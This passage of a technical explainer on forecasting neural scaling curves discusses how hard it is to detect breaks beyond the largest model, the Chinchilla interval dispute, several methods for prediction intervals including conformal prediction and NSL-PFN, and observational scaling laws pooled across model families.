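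Part of that disagreement arose because the usual method had not found the best fit, and its fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a slower search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. On an artificial dataset, they found two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum whose compute requirements differed by a factor of 74.6.

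These ratios can make the disagreement look larger than it would in loss, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. But the usual method reports only one fit, and readers can't tell from its fitting error that other fits would give different forecasts.

### The trace of a bend beyond the largest model

If a break lies beyond the largest measured model, a forecast can include it only if it already affects the measured points. The BNSL formula shows how large this effect is. One break changes the logarithm of the error above the floor by

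c f ln(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

Here c is the size of the change in slope, d is the scale of the break and f sets how gradual it is. The effect lowers the error if the curve steepens and raises it if the curve flattens or turns upwards. With c equal to 1, its size is:

| Sharpness f | At a tenth of the break scale | At half the break scale | At the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
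| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.39 |

For small values, 0.01 means a change of about 1 per cent. A break with f = 0.1 therefore changes the error by about 0.01 per cent at half the break scale. If runs with different seeds differ by 1 per cent, reducing the standard error to the size of that effect would take 10,000 runs at that model size. A break with f = 1 changes the error by tens of per cent, also at half the break scale.

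Even so, the fit may not detect a gradual break, because adjusting the other constants can reproduce much of its effect. For example, with f = 1 and c = 1, the break changes the log errors of three models at 1/200, 1/20 and 1/2 of the break scale by 0.005, 0.049 and 0.405. A straight line with a different slope and height reproduces most of this pattern, leaving discrepancies of only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05.

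If a break makes the curve flatten, a fitted floor can account for the flattening. A power law with a floor can pass exactly through any three points whose model sizes are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, provided the error is falling and the slope on logarithmic axes is getting shallower. With three models, an approaching upturn can therefore look exactly like an approaching floor, as in the two-curve example. A break that steepens the curve is easier to notice, because a power law with a positive floor can only flatten on logarithmic axes.

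Caballero made a similar point about sharpness in an online comment. The data before a break can be used to predict when it will come only if f is large enough, and even then this takes a very large number of seeds.

### An experiment with four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested how close to a break the data must come by training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and averaged results over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

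The released data cover 17 dataset sizes. The loss falls slowly at first, from 2.14 with 160 examples to 2.05 with 384. It then drops to 0.97 with 736 examples and 0.56 with 928. Extending the trend of the first few points would give a loss of about 1.97 at 928 examples, more than three times the true value.

Caballero and colleagues put the break at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720. The released example fits the 14 dataset sizes up to 736 and predicts the other three, the largest of which is only 26 per cent bigger than 736.

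The constants in the released code suggest that the fit needed data from even more of the bend than those numbers imply. In the code, d is 613 examples, not 415, and f is 0.059. With these constants, the slope has made only about 0.1 per cent of its eventual change at 415 examples, half at 613 and 94 per cent at 720, so the bend was nearly over by the time the forecast worked. The paper's 415 is probably where the steepening begins.

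To find out how much of the difficulty came from noise, Caballero and colleagues generated noise-free data from the fitted formula. They still needed points up to about 415 examples. The released simulation succeeds with points at every whole number of examples from 1 to 405 and, according to a note in the code, fails when they stop at 390. Exact values of a known formula determine its constants in principle, even when they come from far below the break. But at 390 examples the break changes the loss by less than 0.02 per cent, and the fitting routine apparently could not recover the constants from so small an effect.

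This break is also very narrow, with most of the change in slope happening between about 540 and 700 examples. A study with tenfold gaps between sizes could easily have no measurement inside such a break. Its results would show a slow decline up to one size and a much lower loss at the next.

Points from before a break can still help forecast the curve after it. Caballero and colleagues describe cases in which the forecast was accurate even though only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the fit must have used information from before the break.

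### Sparse parity and the GPT-3 tasks

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues repeated the test with a small network learning the sparse parity task described earlier. The loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. They averaged each measured point over more than 100 seeds and again generated noiseless data from the fitted formula.

One study found that a fit can extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points come close enough to it. The study measures the distance from the break to the convex hull of the points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If model size is the only input, the convex hull is the range from the smallest to the largest model, so the largest model must be near the break. The study gives no general figure for how near.

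The number of points seems to matter less than where they are. On the same task, Caballero and colleagues varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and report accurate extrapolation even with few points. But even nine is more than most model families offer, and the researchers could train this small network at any size they chose.

Caballero and colleagues' results on GPT-3 are closer to the situation that most forecasters face. For some tasks, fitting the seven smaller models was enough to predict the score of the 175-billion-parameter model, which they attribute to low variation between seeds on those tasks. They write that scores on many other tasks vary so much more between seeds that an accurate forecast would need considerably more than seven points. They show examples of success but do not report how often seven points were enough.

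They also found that results generally vary more between seeds when model size is on the horizontal axis than when dataset size is. Apart from its sharp break, the addition experiment was therefore easier to forecast than a curve across model sizes. Averaging 1,000 runs reduces random variation by a factor of about 32, but training a large language model 1,000 times is too expensive.

### When undetermined constants do little harm

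A fit can predict well even when its constants are badly determined. Physicists and biologists have studied this in sloppy models, in which the data fix a few combinations of constants well and leave the others almost free. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) call the well-determined combinations stiff and the others sloppy, and use the sum of exponentials as their standard example in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*.

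To find these combinations, researchers calculate how much each measured value would change if each constant changed slightly. If J is the table of these changes, with one row for each measurement and one column for each constant, the matrix JᵀJ measures how strongly the data constrain the constants. Stiff combinations have large eigenvalues and sloppy combinations have small ones. In sloppy models, each eigenvalue is typically smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor.

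The levelling curve in the invented example already behaves somewhat like this. With a, b and c expressed as logarithms, the eigenvalues are about 0.38, 0.028 and 0.0005. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the linear approximation gives an uncertainty of about 3 per cent for the stiffest combination, about 12 per cent for the next and more than a factor of two for the sloppiest. The sloppiest combination raises the floor and the exponent while lowering b, and these changes nearly cancel at the three measured sizes.

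Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Transtrum and colleagues explain that predictions remain reliable if they depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data, as they do in interpolation between measured points. The levelling and turning curves differ by less than 0.003 between relative sizes 1 and 100, so a researcher could use either to estimate the error of a model at size 30. Their difference is nearly 40 times larger at size 10,000.

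*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explicitly connects scaling laws to sloppy models. If every model in a study trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data grow together, and the fit cannot reliably separate their effects. This has little effect on forecasts for larger models with the same ratio, provided the trend continues. But a forecast for a different ratio depends on how the fit happened to split the improvement in loss between model size and data.

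*The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of signalling inside cells with 48 unknown constants, fitted to 63 data points. The fit left the constants uncertain by factors of between 50 and a million, yet the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

Determining the constants more precisely can even make predictions worse if the formula is only approximate. From about 164,000 candidates, other researchers had selected five experiments that should have determined all 48 constants to within 10 per cent. White and colleagues simulated these experiments using a more detailed model of the cell as a stand-in for reality. The simpler model no longer fitted well and lost much of its predictive power, because the new experiments depended on details it left out.

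Similarly, adding models to a scaling curve can determine the constants of a power law with a floor very precisely, but this doesn't help predict the curve if it turns upwards beyond the largest model. A prediction interval based on that formula alone wouldn't allow for such a turn. A BNSL does, but changing the constants of a sharp, distant break has almost no effect on the fit to the measured models, even though the forecast beyond the break depends on them.

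## How to state the uncertainty of a forecast

Forecasters can state a forecast's uncertainty with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next measured value with a stated probability. Coverage is how often such intervals actually contain the value. A 95 per cent interval should have 95 per cent coverage, but most published intervals for scaling curves account for only some of the ways a forecast can be wrong.

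### Six sources of uncertainty

A forecast of a larger model's error can miss for six reasons:

- Finite test questions: with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 3 per cent of the measured value when the true error is 0.50, and about 6 per cent when it is 0.20.
- Seeds: a second training run with the same settings would give a different score.
- Imperfect tuning: developers try only a few values of settings such as the learning rate, and may miss the best one by more at some sizes than at others.
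- Fitted constants: a few noisy points leave the slope, height and floor of the curve uncertain.
- Choice of formula: the true curve may have a different shape from the fitted one.
- An unseen break: the curve may bend beyond the largest measured model.

Questions, seeds and tuning produce scatter around the curve if their effects vary independently from one model to the next. But if developers tune their large models less carefully than their small ones, the whole curve becomes shallower, which is a worse error and does not show up in the scatter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that better tuning could change a scaling law substantially if models of different sizes respond to it differently.

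The table lists the methods described below and what their intervals include.

| Method | Scatter of the new measurement | Fitted constants | Choice of formula | Unseen break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line interval | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bootstrap (refitting on resampled data) | Only if added separately | Yes | No | No |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (sampling plausible constants) | Yes, if the forecast includes noise | Yes | No | Only if the formula and the prior allow one |
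| Averaging over formulas | Yes, if each forecast includes noise | Yes | Among the formulas listed | Only if a listed formula allows one |
| Conformal prediction (reusing past forecast errors) | Yes | Yes | As far as it affected past forecasts | Only if past forecasts met similar breaks |
| NSL-PFN (a network trained on synthetic curves) | Yes | Yes | Among the curve types in its training | A recovery after a rise, but not a rise after a fall |

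### An interval for a straight line

The simplest interval is for a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If a researcher fits the line to n models, the half-width of the prediction interval is

t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here xᵢ is the logarithm of a model's size, x̄ is the average of the xᵢ, and x* is the logarithm of the size to be forecast. The scatter s is √(Σrᵢ²/(n − 2)), where each residual rᵢ is the gap between a measured value and the line. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for s being an estimate.

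If four model sizes are a factor of ten apart, they can be placed at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a forecast two factors of ten beyond the largest is at position 5. The average position of the four sizes is 1.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 5. The three terms under the root are 1, 0.25 and 2.45, so the root is 1.92. With two spare points, t is 4.30 for a 95 per cent interval. If s is 0.02 in natural logarithms, or about 2 per cent, the half-width is 4.30 × 1.92 × 0.02, or 0.17 log units. If the model's forecast error rate is 0.20, the interval is 0.17 to 0.24.

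The 1 under the root comes from the scatter of the new measurement, the 0.25 from uncertainty about the line's height, and the 2.45 from uncertainty about its slope. The slope therefore contributes two-thirds of the variance, and its share grows as the forecast extends further. Zhao and Ren (2026) illustrate the same widening with synthetic data in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, and note that their band depends on the power law and its floor being right.

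The multiplier grows quickly as the number of models falls. In every row of the next table, the model sizes are a factor of ten apart, the scatter is 0.02, and the forecast is for a model 100 times the size of the largest one fitted.

| Sizes fitted | Spare points | t | Half-width | Interval around a forecast of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.61 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
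| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.45 | 0.07 | 0.19 to 0.21 |

The multiplier is so large because a few points can lie close to a line by luck. With two spare points, s is less than a third of the true noise about one time in ten. Intervals that used the familiar multiplier of 1.96 would have 81 per cent coverage with two spare points and 70 per cent with one, instead of 95. With no spare points, the line passes through every measurement, so there are no residuals to estimate the noise from.

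Repeated runs can narrow the interval. If a researcher already knew the noise level from running many seeds at a small size, the right multiplier would be 1.96, and the half-width with three sizes would fall from 0.61 to 0.09. This assumes that large models are as noisy as small ones. Sampling noise from the test questions is enough to make that assumption false, because its effect on the log error grows as the error falls. At an error of 0.20, keeping this noise down to 0.02 takes 10,000 questions.

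Adding a floor to the fit leaves one fewer spare point. Suppose four models follow the levelling curve from the earlier two-curve example, with a scatter of 0.02 around a fitted power law with a floor. Only one point is spare, so t is 12.7. In a linear approximation, the half-width at 100 times the largest model's size is 0.63. The forecast there is 0.31, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.58, which nearly reaches the smallest model's error of 0.60.

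Even an interval this wide assumes that the formula is right. If four points lay exactly on a straight line, s would be zero and the straight-line interval would have no width, even though there could be a sharp break just beyond the fourth point.

### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the half-width. In the simplest version, a researcher draws n points at random from the n measured ones, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher takes the middle 95 per cent of the refitted values as the interval.

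Bootstrapping works badly with only a few points. There are 256 equally likely ways to draw four points from four with replacement. Only 24 include all four points, and these reproduce the original fit. Another 144 include three different points, which a power law with a floor will usually pass through exactly. The other 88, about a third, include only one or two, too few to determine the curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes a bootstrap from three points as "essentially degenerate" even for a straight line, and uses four points to get a more cautious estimate.

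The residual bootstrap avoids losing sizes by keeping every model in place. It draws residuals at random, with repeats allowed, adds them to the fitted curve and refits. But fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so the residuals are smaller than the true noise. In the four-point example above, their typical size is 0.014 instead of 0.02. The resulting interval also leaves out the scatter of the new measurement and the large t multiplier, so its half-width is roughly 0.05 instead of the correct 0.17.

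*M3* (2026), a study of models of financial-market trading that is unrelated to the formula M3, used this method on 20 runs, with five model sizes each trained on four amounts of data. With 2,000 refits, the 95 per cent interval for the exponent of model size ran from 0.26 to 0.51. *M3* notes that this interval assumes the formula is correct and leaves out variation between runs, since each combination was run only once. Although the interval for the exponent was wide, a fit without the largest size predicted the losses at that size, one step ahead, to within 1.12 per cent.

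The wild bootstrap keeps each residual with its own model and flips its sign at random before refitting the curve. This allows for noise that differs between small and large models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* used 4,000 such refits for each curve, with a correction for bias and skew. But with four sizes there are only 16 patterns of signs, so thousands of refits repeat the same 16 datasets. If the formula has as many constants as points, all the residuals are zero and the interval has zero width. The paper also found that its fitted constants nearly always changed with the range of sizes included in the fit, and its intervals do not account for this.

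Published intervals that look alike can measure different things. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fits its curves once and then resamples only the held-out results. It states that its 95 per cent intervals exclude variation between seeds and uncertainty in the fit. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits on random selections of 90 per cent of its data, drawn without repeats, and reports the spread as a 90 per cent confidence interval. Any two such selections share most of their points, so for an estimate that behaves like an average, the spread is only a third of the true standard error. Some of the paper's intervals for the best design contain a single value, such as 2 to 2. This shows that removing a tenth of the data does not change the choice, but it gives little indication of how a new set of runs would turn out.

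### The Chinchilla interval

A dispute about DeepMind's language model Chinchilla shows how a bootstrap can go wrong even with hundreds of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to learn how to divide compute between model size and data. They fitted the standard formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). Their interval for this exponent was 0.454 to 0.455.

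In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's runs from a published figure and refitted the formula. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a bootstrap standard error of 0.018. The resulting 80 per cent interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the one DeepMind reported. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

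The cause was that the fitting routine minimized the average penalty per run instead of the total, which triggered its stopping rule too early in both the original fit and the bootstrap. The refitted constants had barely moved from their starting values when the routine stopped, so they hardly differed from one another. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

The mistake affected the estimate as well as its interval. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's fitted constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods.

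*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the dispute with software that reads exact coordinates from published figures. It recovered 115 runs and found an interval about 0.045 wide, so errors in tracing the figure don't explain the wide interval. The interval was narrow again when each refit started from the original solution instead of from scratch.

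Researchers often start each refit from the original solution to save time, which is harmless if the routine runs until it reaches the new best fit. To check that it does, they can repeat some refits from several distant starting points. If the interval widens, its original width came from the fitting routine, not the data.

### Sampling plausible constants

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution assigned to the curve's constants before seeing the data. They then give more weight to constants that make the measured values likely. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples the constants using a random walk designed to visit each combination in proportion to its weight. Each visited combination gives a forecast, and together the forecasts form a distribution.

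Unlike least squares, a Bayesian fit still gives an answer when there are more constants than measured points, but that answer depends heavily on the prior. If a distant break has no visible effect on the measured points, the fit doesn't change the distribution of the break's position or the forecast probability that the curve will bend.

Lee and colleagues ran this method with each of the formulas M1 to M4 and with BNSL, treating the size of the noise as another unknown constant. They scored the forecasts by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigns to the values measured later. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that is confident but wrong scores very low. On 16 double-descent curves, the pure power law scored −10.6, M4 scored −0.3 and BNSL scored 1.3. The power law cannot represent a rise, so its forecasts were often confident and wrong.

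Lengthening the random walks from 150 samples to as many as 3,000 brought only marginal gains, and some of the BNSL runs failed to converge.

### Averaging over rival formulas

A forecaster who is unsure of the formula can fit several and weight each by how well it explains the data, with a penalty for extra constants. With few points, the weights may stay close to their initial values.

The levelling and turning curves from the two-curve example fit the same three points equally well, so if they start with equal weights, each stays at 50 per cent. Suppose the researcher then tests a fourth model at a relative size of 1,000, using 500 questions, and its error is exactly what the levelling curve predicts. If the researcher holds both curves fixed, the weight on the levelling curve rises only to 67 per cent. At a relative size of 10,000, the levelling curve predicts an error of 0.32 and the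 turning curve predicts 0.41. Reporting both forecasts with their weights is more informative than reporting their weighted average of about 0.35, which neither curve predicts.

Model averaging accounts for uncertainty only among the formulas included. A mixture of M1, M2, M3 and M4 gives no probability to a turning point, whatever their weights.

### Using past forecast errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. Bryant and Liu adopted it because the bootstrap estimates how much the fitted curve might vary, not how far a new measurement might lie from it. A bootstrap interval also keeps shrinking with more runs, even if the formula is wrong.

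Their procedure imitates extrapolation inside the data they already have:

1. Sort the runs along the axis to be extrapolated, such as compute.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40 per cent.
3. Predict every run above that cut, and record the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss.
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, until it passes 85 per cent.
5. Find the range that leaves out the lowest 5 per cent and the highest 5 per cent of the recorded errors.

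That range gives a 90 per cent interval, which need not be symmetric. Suppose it runs from −0.03 to 0.08, with the forecasts more often too high than too low. A predicted loss of 2.50 then has an interval from 2.50 × e^(−0.08) to 2.50 × e^(0.03), or 2.31 to 2.58. The interval includes the combined error from noise, uncertain constants and a badly chosen formula, provided that they affected the earlier forecasts too.

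The method's guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new forecast error must be like another draw from the same pool as the old ones, so that their order carries no information. Extrapolation makes this assumption less plausible because the new model is larger than all the earlier ones. Bryant and Liu try to preserve exchangeability by testing their forecasts along the same axis, model size. But their interval has the same relative width however far the forecast extends, and a break in the curve beyond the largest earlier model would make the new error unlike any in the pool.

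The method also needs more forecast errors than a small model family can provide. A 90 per cent interval of this kind requires at least 19, and a 95 per cent interval requires 39. With five model sizes, a researcher could fit a straight line to the smallest two, then three, then four, and predict the remaining sizes each time, which gives six errors. Even if these were exchangeable, the range from the lowest to the highest would be only a 71 per cent interval. The errors are also closely related, because they are calculated from the same few measurements.

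### Measured coverage

Checking coverage requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Bryant and Liu plot 90 per cent bands for seven language models that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Their own formula's forecasts were close to the measured losses and had narrow bands, while the Chinchilla formula overestimated the losses and had a wider band. Seven runs are too few to confirm 90 per cent coverage, because if the true coverage were only 65 per cent, all seven losses would still fall inside the band about one time in 20.

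*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports coverage for two networks that forecast a model's accuracy later in its training. Their 80 per cent intervals contained 74.6 and 77.6 per cent of the measured values, so they were only slightly too narrow. However, the networks forecast accuracy later in the same training run, not the accuracy of a larger model.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95 per cent intervals for benchmark scores using published models from many families, and reports that nearly all the intervals contained the measured score. Their width came mainly from variation in the scores themselves, not from uncertainty about the fitted constants, so adding more models would do little to narrow them.

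Coverage is harder to achieve away from the data. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) derive an interval for neural networks and other curved functions in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*. Like the straight-line interval, it widens as a new input becomes less like the measured ones. In their experiments, which included inputs from regions with no measurements, the bootstrap's coverage was too low. But their interval doesn't account for bias, which includes the error from a formula that cannot match the true curve.

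### A network trained on synthetic curves

Lee and colleagues handle uncertainty about the formula differently. They trained a neural network, NSL-PFN, on more than a million artificial scaling curves, and it forecasts new curves directly. PFN stands for prior-data fitted network, because the artificial curves serve as the prior.

The training has four steps. First, a program generates a curve of one of three types:

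- Down: a single falling segment, using M3 or M4.
- Down-down: two to four falling segments joined at random places, each using M3 or M4.
- Down-up-down: a falling segment, an S-shaped rise and another falling segment, as in double descent.

To train the network, a program first makes a curve by rescaling segments by random amounts, joining them and adding noise. It then cuts the curve at a random position. The points before the cut serve as measurements, and those after it are the values to forecast. The network reads the measurements and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 narrow ranges in which a later value might fall. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the true values more probability. Lee and colleagues repeated this on 1.6 million curves, which took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor.

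To make a forecast, a researcher enters the measured points into the trained network, which outputs a probability distribution for any larger scale. The median is the best single guess. The researcher does not have to fit constants or choose the number of breaks, because the network has learned how a curve tends to continue from its early points.

Lee and colleagues tested the network on real curves and compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo and with LC-PFN, an earlier network of the same kind for learning curves that do not change direction. They also measured calibration error, the average squared gap between a stated confidence level and the share of true values that fell within it. The best alternative's score is in brackets.

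| Real curves | Number | RMSLE | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | 16 | 0.034 | 2.57 (1.32) | 0.083 (0.150) |
| Image classification | 72 | 0.028 | 3.33 (3.02) | 0.051 (0.038) |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 0.019 | 2.77 (2.53) | 0.115 (0.124) |
| Training runs of many language models | 192 | 0.027 | 2.79 (2.80) | 0.062 (0.099) |

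The gain was largest on double descent. A difference of 1.24 in log-likelihood means the network typically assigned the true values about 3.5 times as much probability density as LC-PFN did. On the 192 training runs, LC-PFN did slightly better.

The calibration scores are less impressive than the comparison suggests. If the confidence levels were evenly spaced, intervals that never contained the true value would score about 0.33. A score of 0.083 corresponds to a typical gap of 29 percentage points between the stated and actual frequency. Some of that gap may come from small samples, since errors along one curve tend to have the same sign. Still, a forecaster should not assume that the network's 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

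Most of these tests also extrapolate the amount of data or training rather than model size. Only some of the double-descent curves and a set of 24 curves from small language models of increasing width extrapolate model size. Those 24 curves have seven points each, so they most closely match a typical model family. The network had a modest lead on them, with a log-likelihood of 2.34 compared with 2.08 for the best alternative. It was trained on artificial curves with between 50 and 500 points.

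The choice of artificial training curves greatly affects the network's forecast error. When Lee and colleagues trained versions of the network on unbroken curves, using both M3 and M4 gave a lower RMSLE than using either alone on three of the four sets, which is some evidence for averaging over formulas. But on double descent, the mixture did worse than M4 alone, at 0.071 against 0.058. Adding breaks to the training curves lowered the RMSLE to 0.051, and adding rising segments lowered it to 0.033. On the language curves, which are simpler, the rising segments made the forecasts slightly worse.

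Lee and colleagues chose by hand the ranges used to randomly generate the artificial curves, so that the shapes resembled real curves from various fields. If those real curves included ones like the test curves, the results may be better than a forecaster would get on an unfamiliar task.

### Starting from four points

A forecast distribution can also show where another measurement would be most useful. Lee and colleagues tested this with a version of the network also trained to fill gaps between measured points. They gave it four points from a real curve and had it forecast the rest. They then revealed the point whose most probable range of values had the lowest probability, and repeated this step while tracking the log-likelihood of the points still hidden.

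The network did much better overall than Markov chain Monte Carlo, and its forecasts kept improving as it received more points. The test left out the 24 small-language-model curves because seven points were too few for the experiment. It also treated every point as equally expensive to measure, but the most uncertain point on a real scaling curve often comes from the largest, most expensive model.

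### What the network cannot foresee

The artificial curves contain many upturns, but the network never has to predict one from a falling curve. In the down-up-down type, the cut always comes after the rise has begun. In the down-down type, it always comes within the last segment, so the final break is already in the measurements. Lee and colleagues chose these rules because they consider a break after a steady fall too hard to predict. They argue that training on such cases would make the network's intervals too wide and its forecasts poor.

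As the rules would suggest, in the double-descent examples that Lee and colleagues show, the network forecasts an eventual fall when the measurements end on a rise. When they end before the rise starts, it wrongly extends the fall. None of the three types begins with a rise, so the training curves don't cover a task on which error grows from the smallest model onwards, unless a brief fall comes first.

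A forecaster whose measurements all fall with model size can report an interval that assumes no new break and, separately, the probability that a break will occur before the forecast size. Suppose the interval covers the result 95 per cent of the time when there is no break, and the chance of a break is 10 per cent. If a break would nearly always put the result outside the interval, the overall coverage is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. The probability of a break has to come from evidence other than the curve itself, such as how often curves for similar tasks have bent at larger sizes.

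## Pooling models from many families

A family of four or five models seldom shows whether its curve will bend, but developers have published hundreds of other models and tested them on the same benchmarks. If models from different families follow a common curve, a forecaster can fit them all together. However, families differ in training data and design as well as size, so two models trained with the same compute can have very different scores.

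### Observational scaling laws

An observational scaling law is a relation fitted to already published models from many families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built one from 77 models in 21 families. They wanted to forecast a model's error on a target task, and their method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
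2. Compress the eight columns into three capability scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture the most variation between models.
3. Within each family, fit a straight line from the logarithm of training compute to each capability score: S = θ log C + ν. Each family has its own θ and ν.
4. Across all families together, fit an S-shaped curve from the capability scores to the error on the target task: y = h / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + α.

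The constant h is the highest error the curve can reach, and it came out at 1 in most of their fits.

The three scores together account for about 97 per cent of the variation in the table, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80 per cent. The first score is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. The straight lines in step 3 explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in the first score within each family, but they fit the other two scores less closely.

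The method assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these shared capabilities, so two models with the same three scores should have the same error on the target task, regardless of who built them or how much compute they used. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert every model's scores into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would need to match them, which puts all the families on one horizontal axis.

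### What pooling adds to a small family

Suppose a forecaster has five families of four models each. Fitting a separate S-curve to each family takes two constants, a slope and a position, which leaves two spare points per family. With h fixed at 1, the pooled curve in step 4 has four constants for all 20 models, which leaves 16 spare points. Pooling therefore reduces the multiplier for a 95 per cent prediction interval from 4.30 to 2.12. It also fills in gaps along the horizontal axis, where a single family might have one model per factor of ten.

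Pooling could also make it possible to use formulas with more constants, such as a one-break BNSL, which has six. If a single capability score were enough to put all the families on one curve, the forecaster could fit that formula to all 20 points.

Models in one family share a recipe, however, so they tend to fall on the same side of the common curve, and the 20 models are not 20 independent measurements. If nearly all the scatter came from differences between families, the pooled fit would effectively have closer to five points than 20. The forecaster can check for this by leaving out one whole family at a time instead of single models.

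### Tests on held-out models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and held out the 30 trained with more. Other researchers had called some of the target tasks emergent, meaning that small models do little better than guessing and performance then seems to jump in larger ones. The four main examples were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

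With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth S-curves. Forecasts based on capability scores were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute, even when the models in the fit scored only slightly better than guessing. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value, because the fit would otherwise have included many models with nearly perfect scores. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well for the emergent tasks.

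These tests are easier than forecasting the performance of a model that nobody has trained. Ruan and colleagues calculated each held-out model's capability scores from its measured benchmark results, then used those scores to predict its error on the target task. For an untrained model, the forecaster would first have to extrapolate the capability scores using the family's straight lines in step 3. If the actual scores bent away from those lines, the mistake would carry over into the forecast.

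Evaluating dozens of models on a new task is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would do nearly as well. They considered including or excluding each family as a whole, and chose the combination that minimized the expected prediction error of a linear fit:

trace[ SᵀS (S_Mᵀ S_M)^(−1) ]

S is the table of capability scores for all the models, and S_M contains only the rows for the chosen ones. The calculation doesn't use any results from the target task. In a test on mathematics word problems, 12 of the 47 models gave nearly the same forecasts as all of them, while randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 models. Their recommended set of 12 with no size limit is:

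- Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters
- Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion
- DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion
- Falcon with 1, 7, 40 and 180 billion

These models are from 2023 and 2024, so a forecaster today would rerun the selection with newer ones. The criterion also assumes that z is linear in the capability scores, and it isn't designed to select models where a bend might be.

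### Curves that reverse

The S-curve in step 4 either only rises or only falls as z increases. Within a family, each capability score is linear in log C, so z is also linear in log C. The forecast error for that family therefore moves in only one direction as C increases, so the method cannot predict a turning point.

In an invented example where the real curve bends, families A and B each have three models, and error depends only on a capability score that rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. Family A is more efficient, so its models start at a score of 2, while family B's start at 0.

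| Training compute | Family A: score | Family A: error | Family B: score | Family B: error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10^21 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The average is flat when plotted against compute, so the bend disappears. The six models' error rates form a hump when plotted against capability, rising from 0.40 to 0.60 at a score of 2 and then falling back to 0.40. An S-curve fitted to these points is a flat line at 0.50, so it also misses the hump.

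A link that can turn would capture it. The simplest change is to add a squared term, so that z = α + w₁S + w₂S². This requires one extra constant and puts the turning point at S* = −w₁/(2w₂) for every family. The compute at the turning point differs between families and is given by log C* = (S* − ν)/θ. In the example, it is 10^20 for family A and 10^22 for family B.

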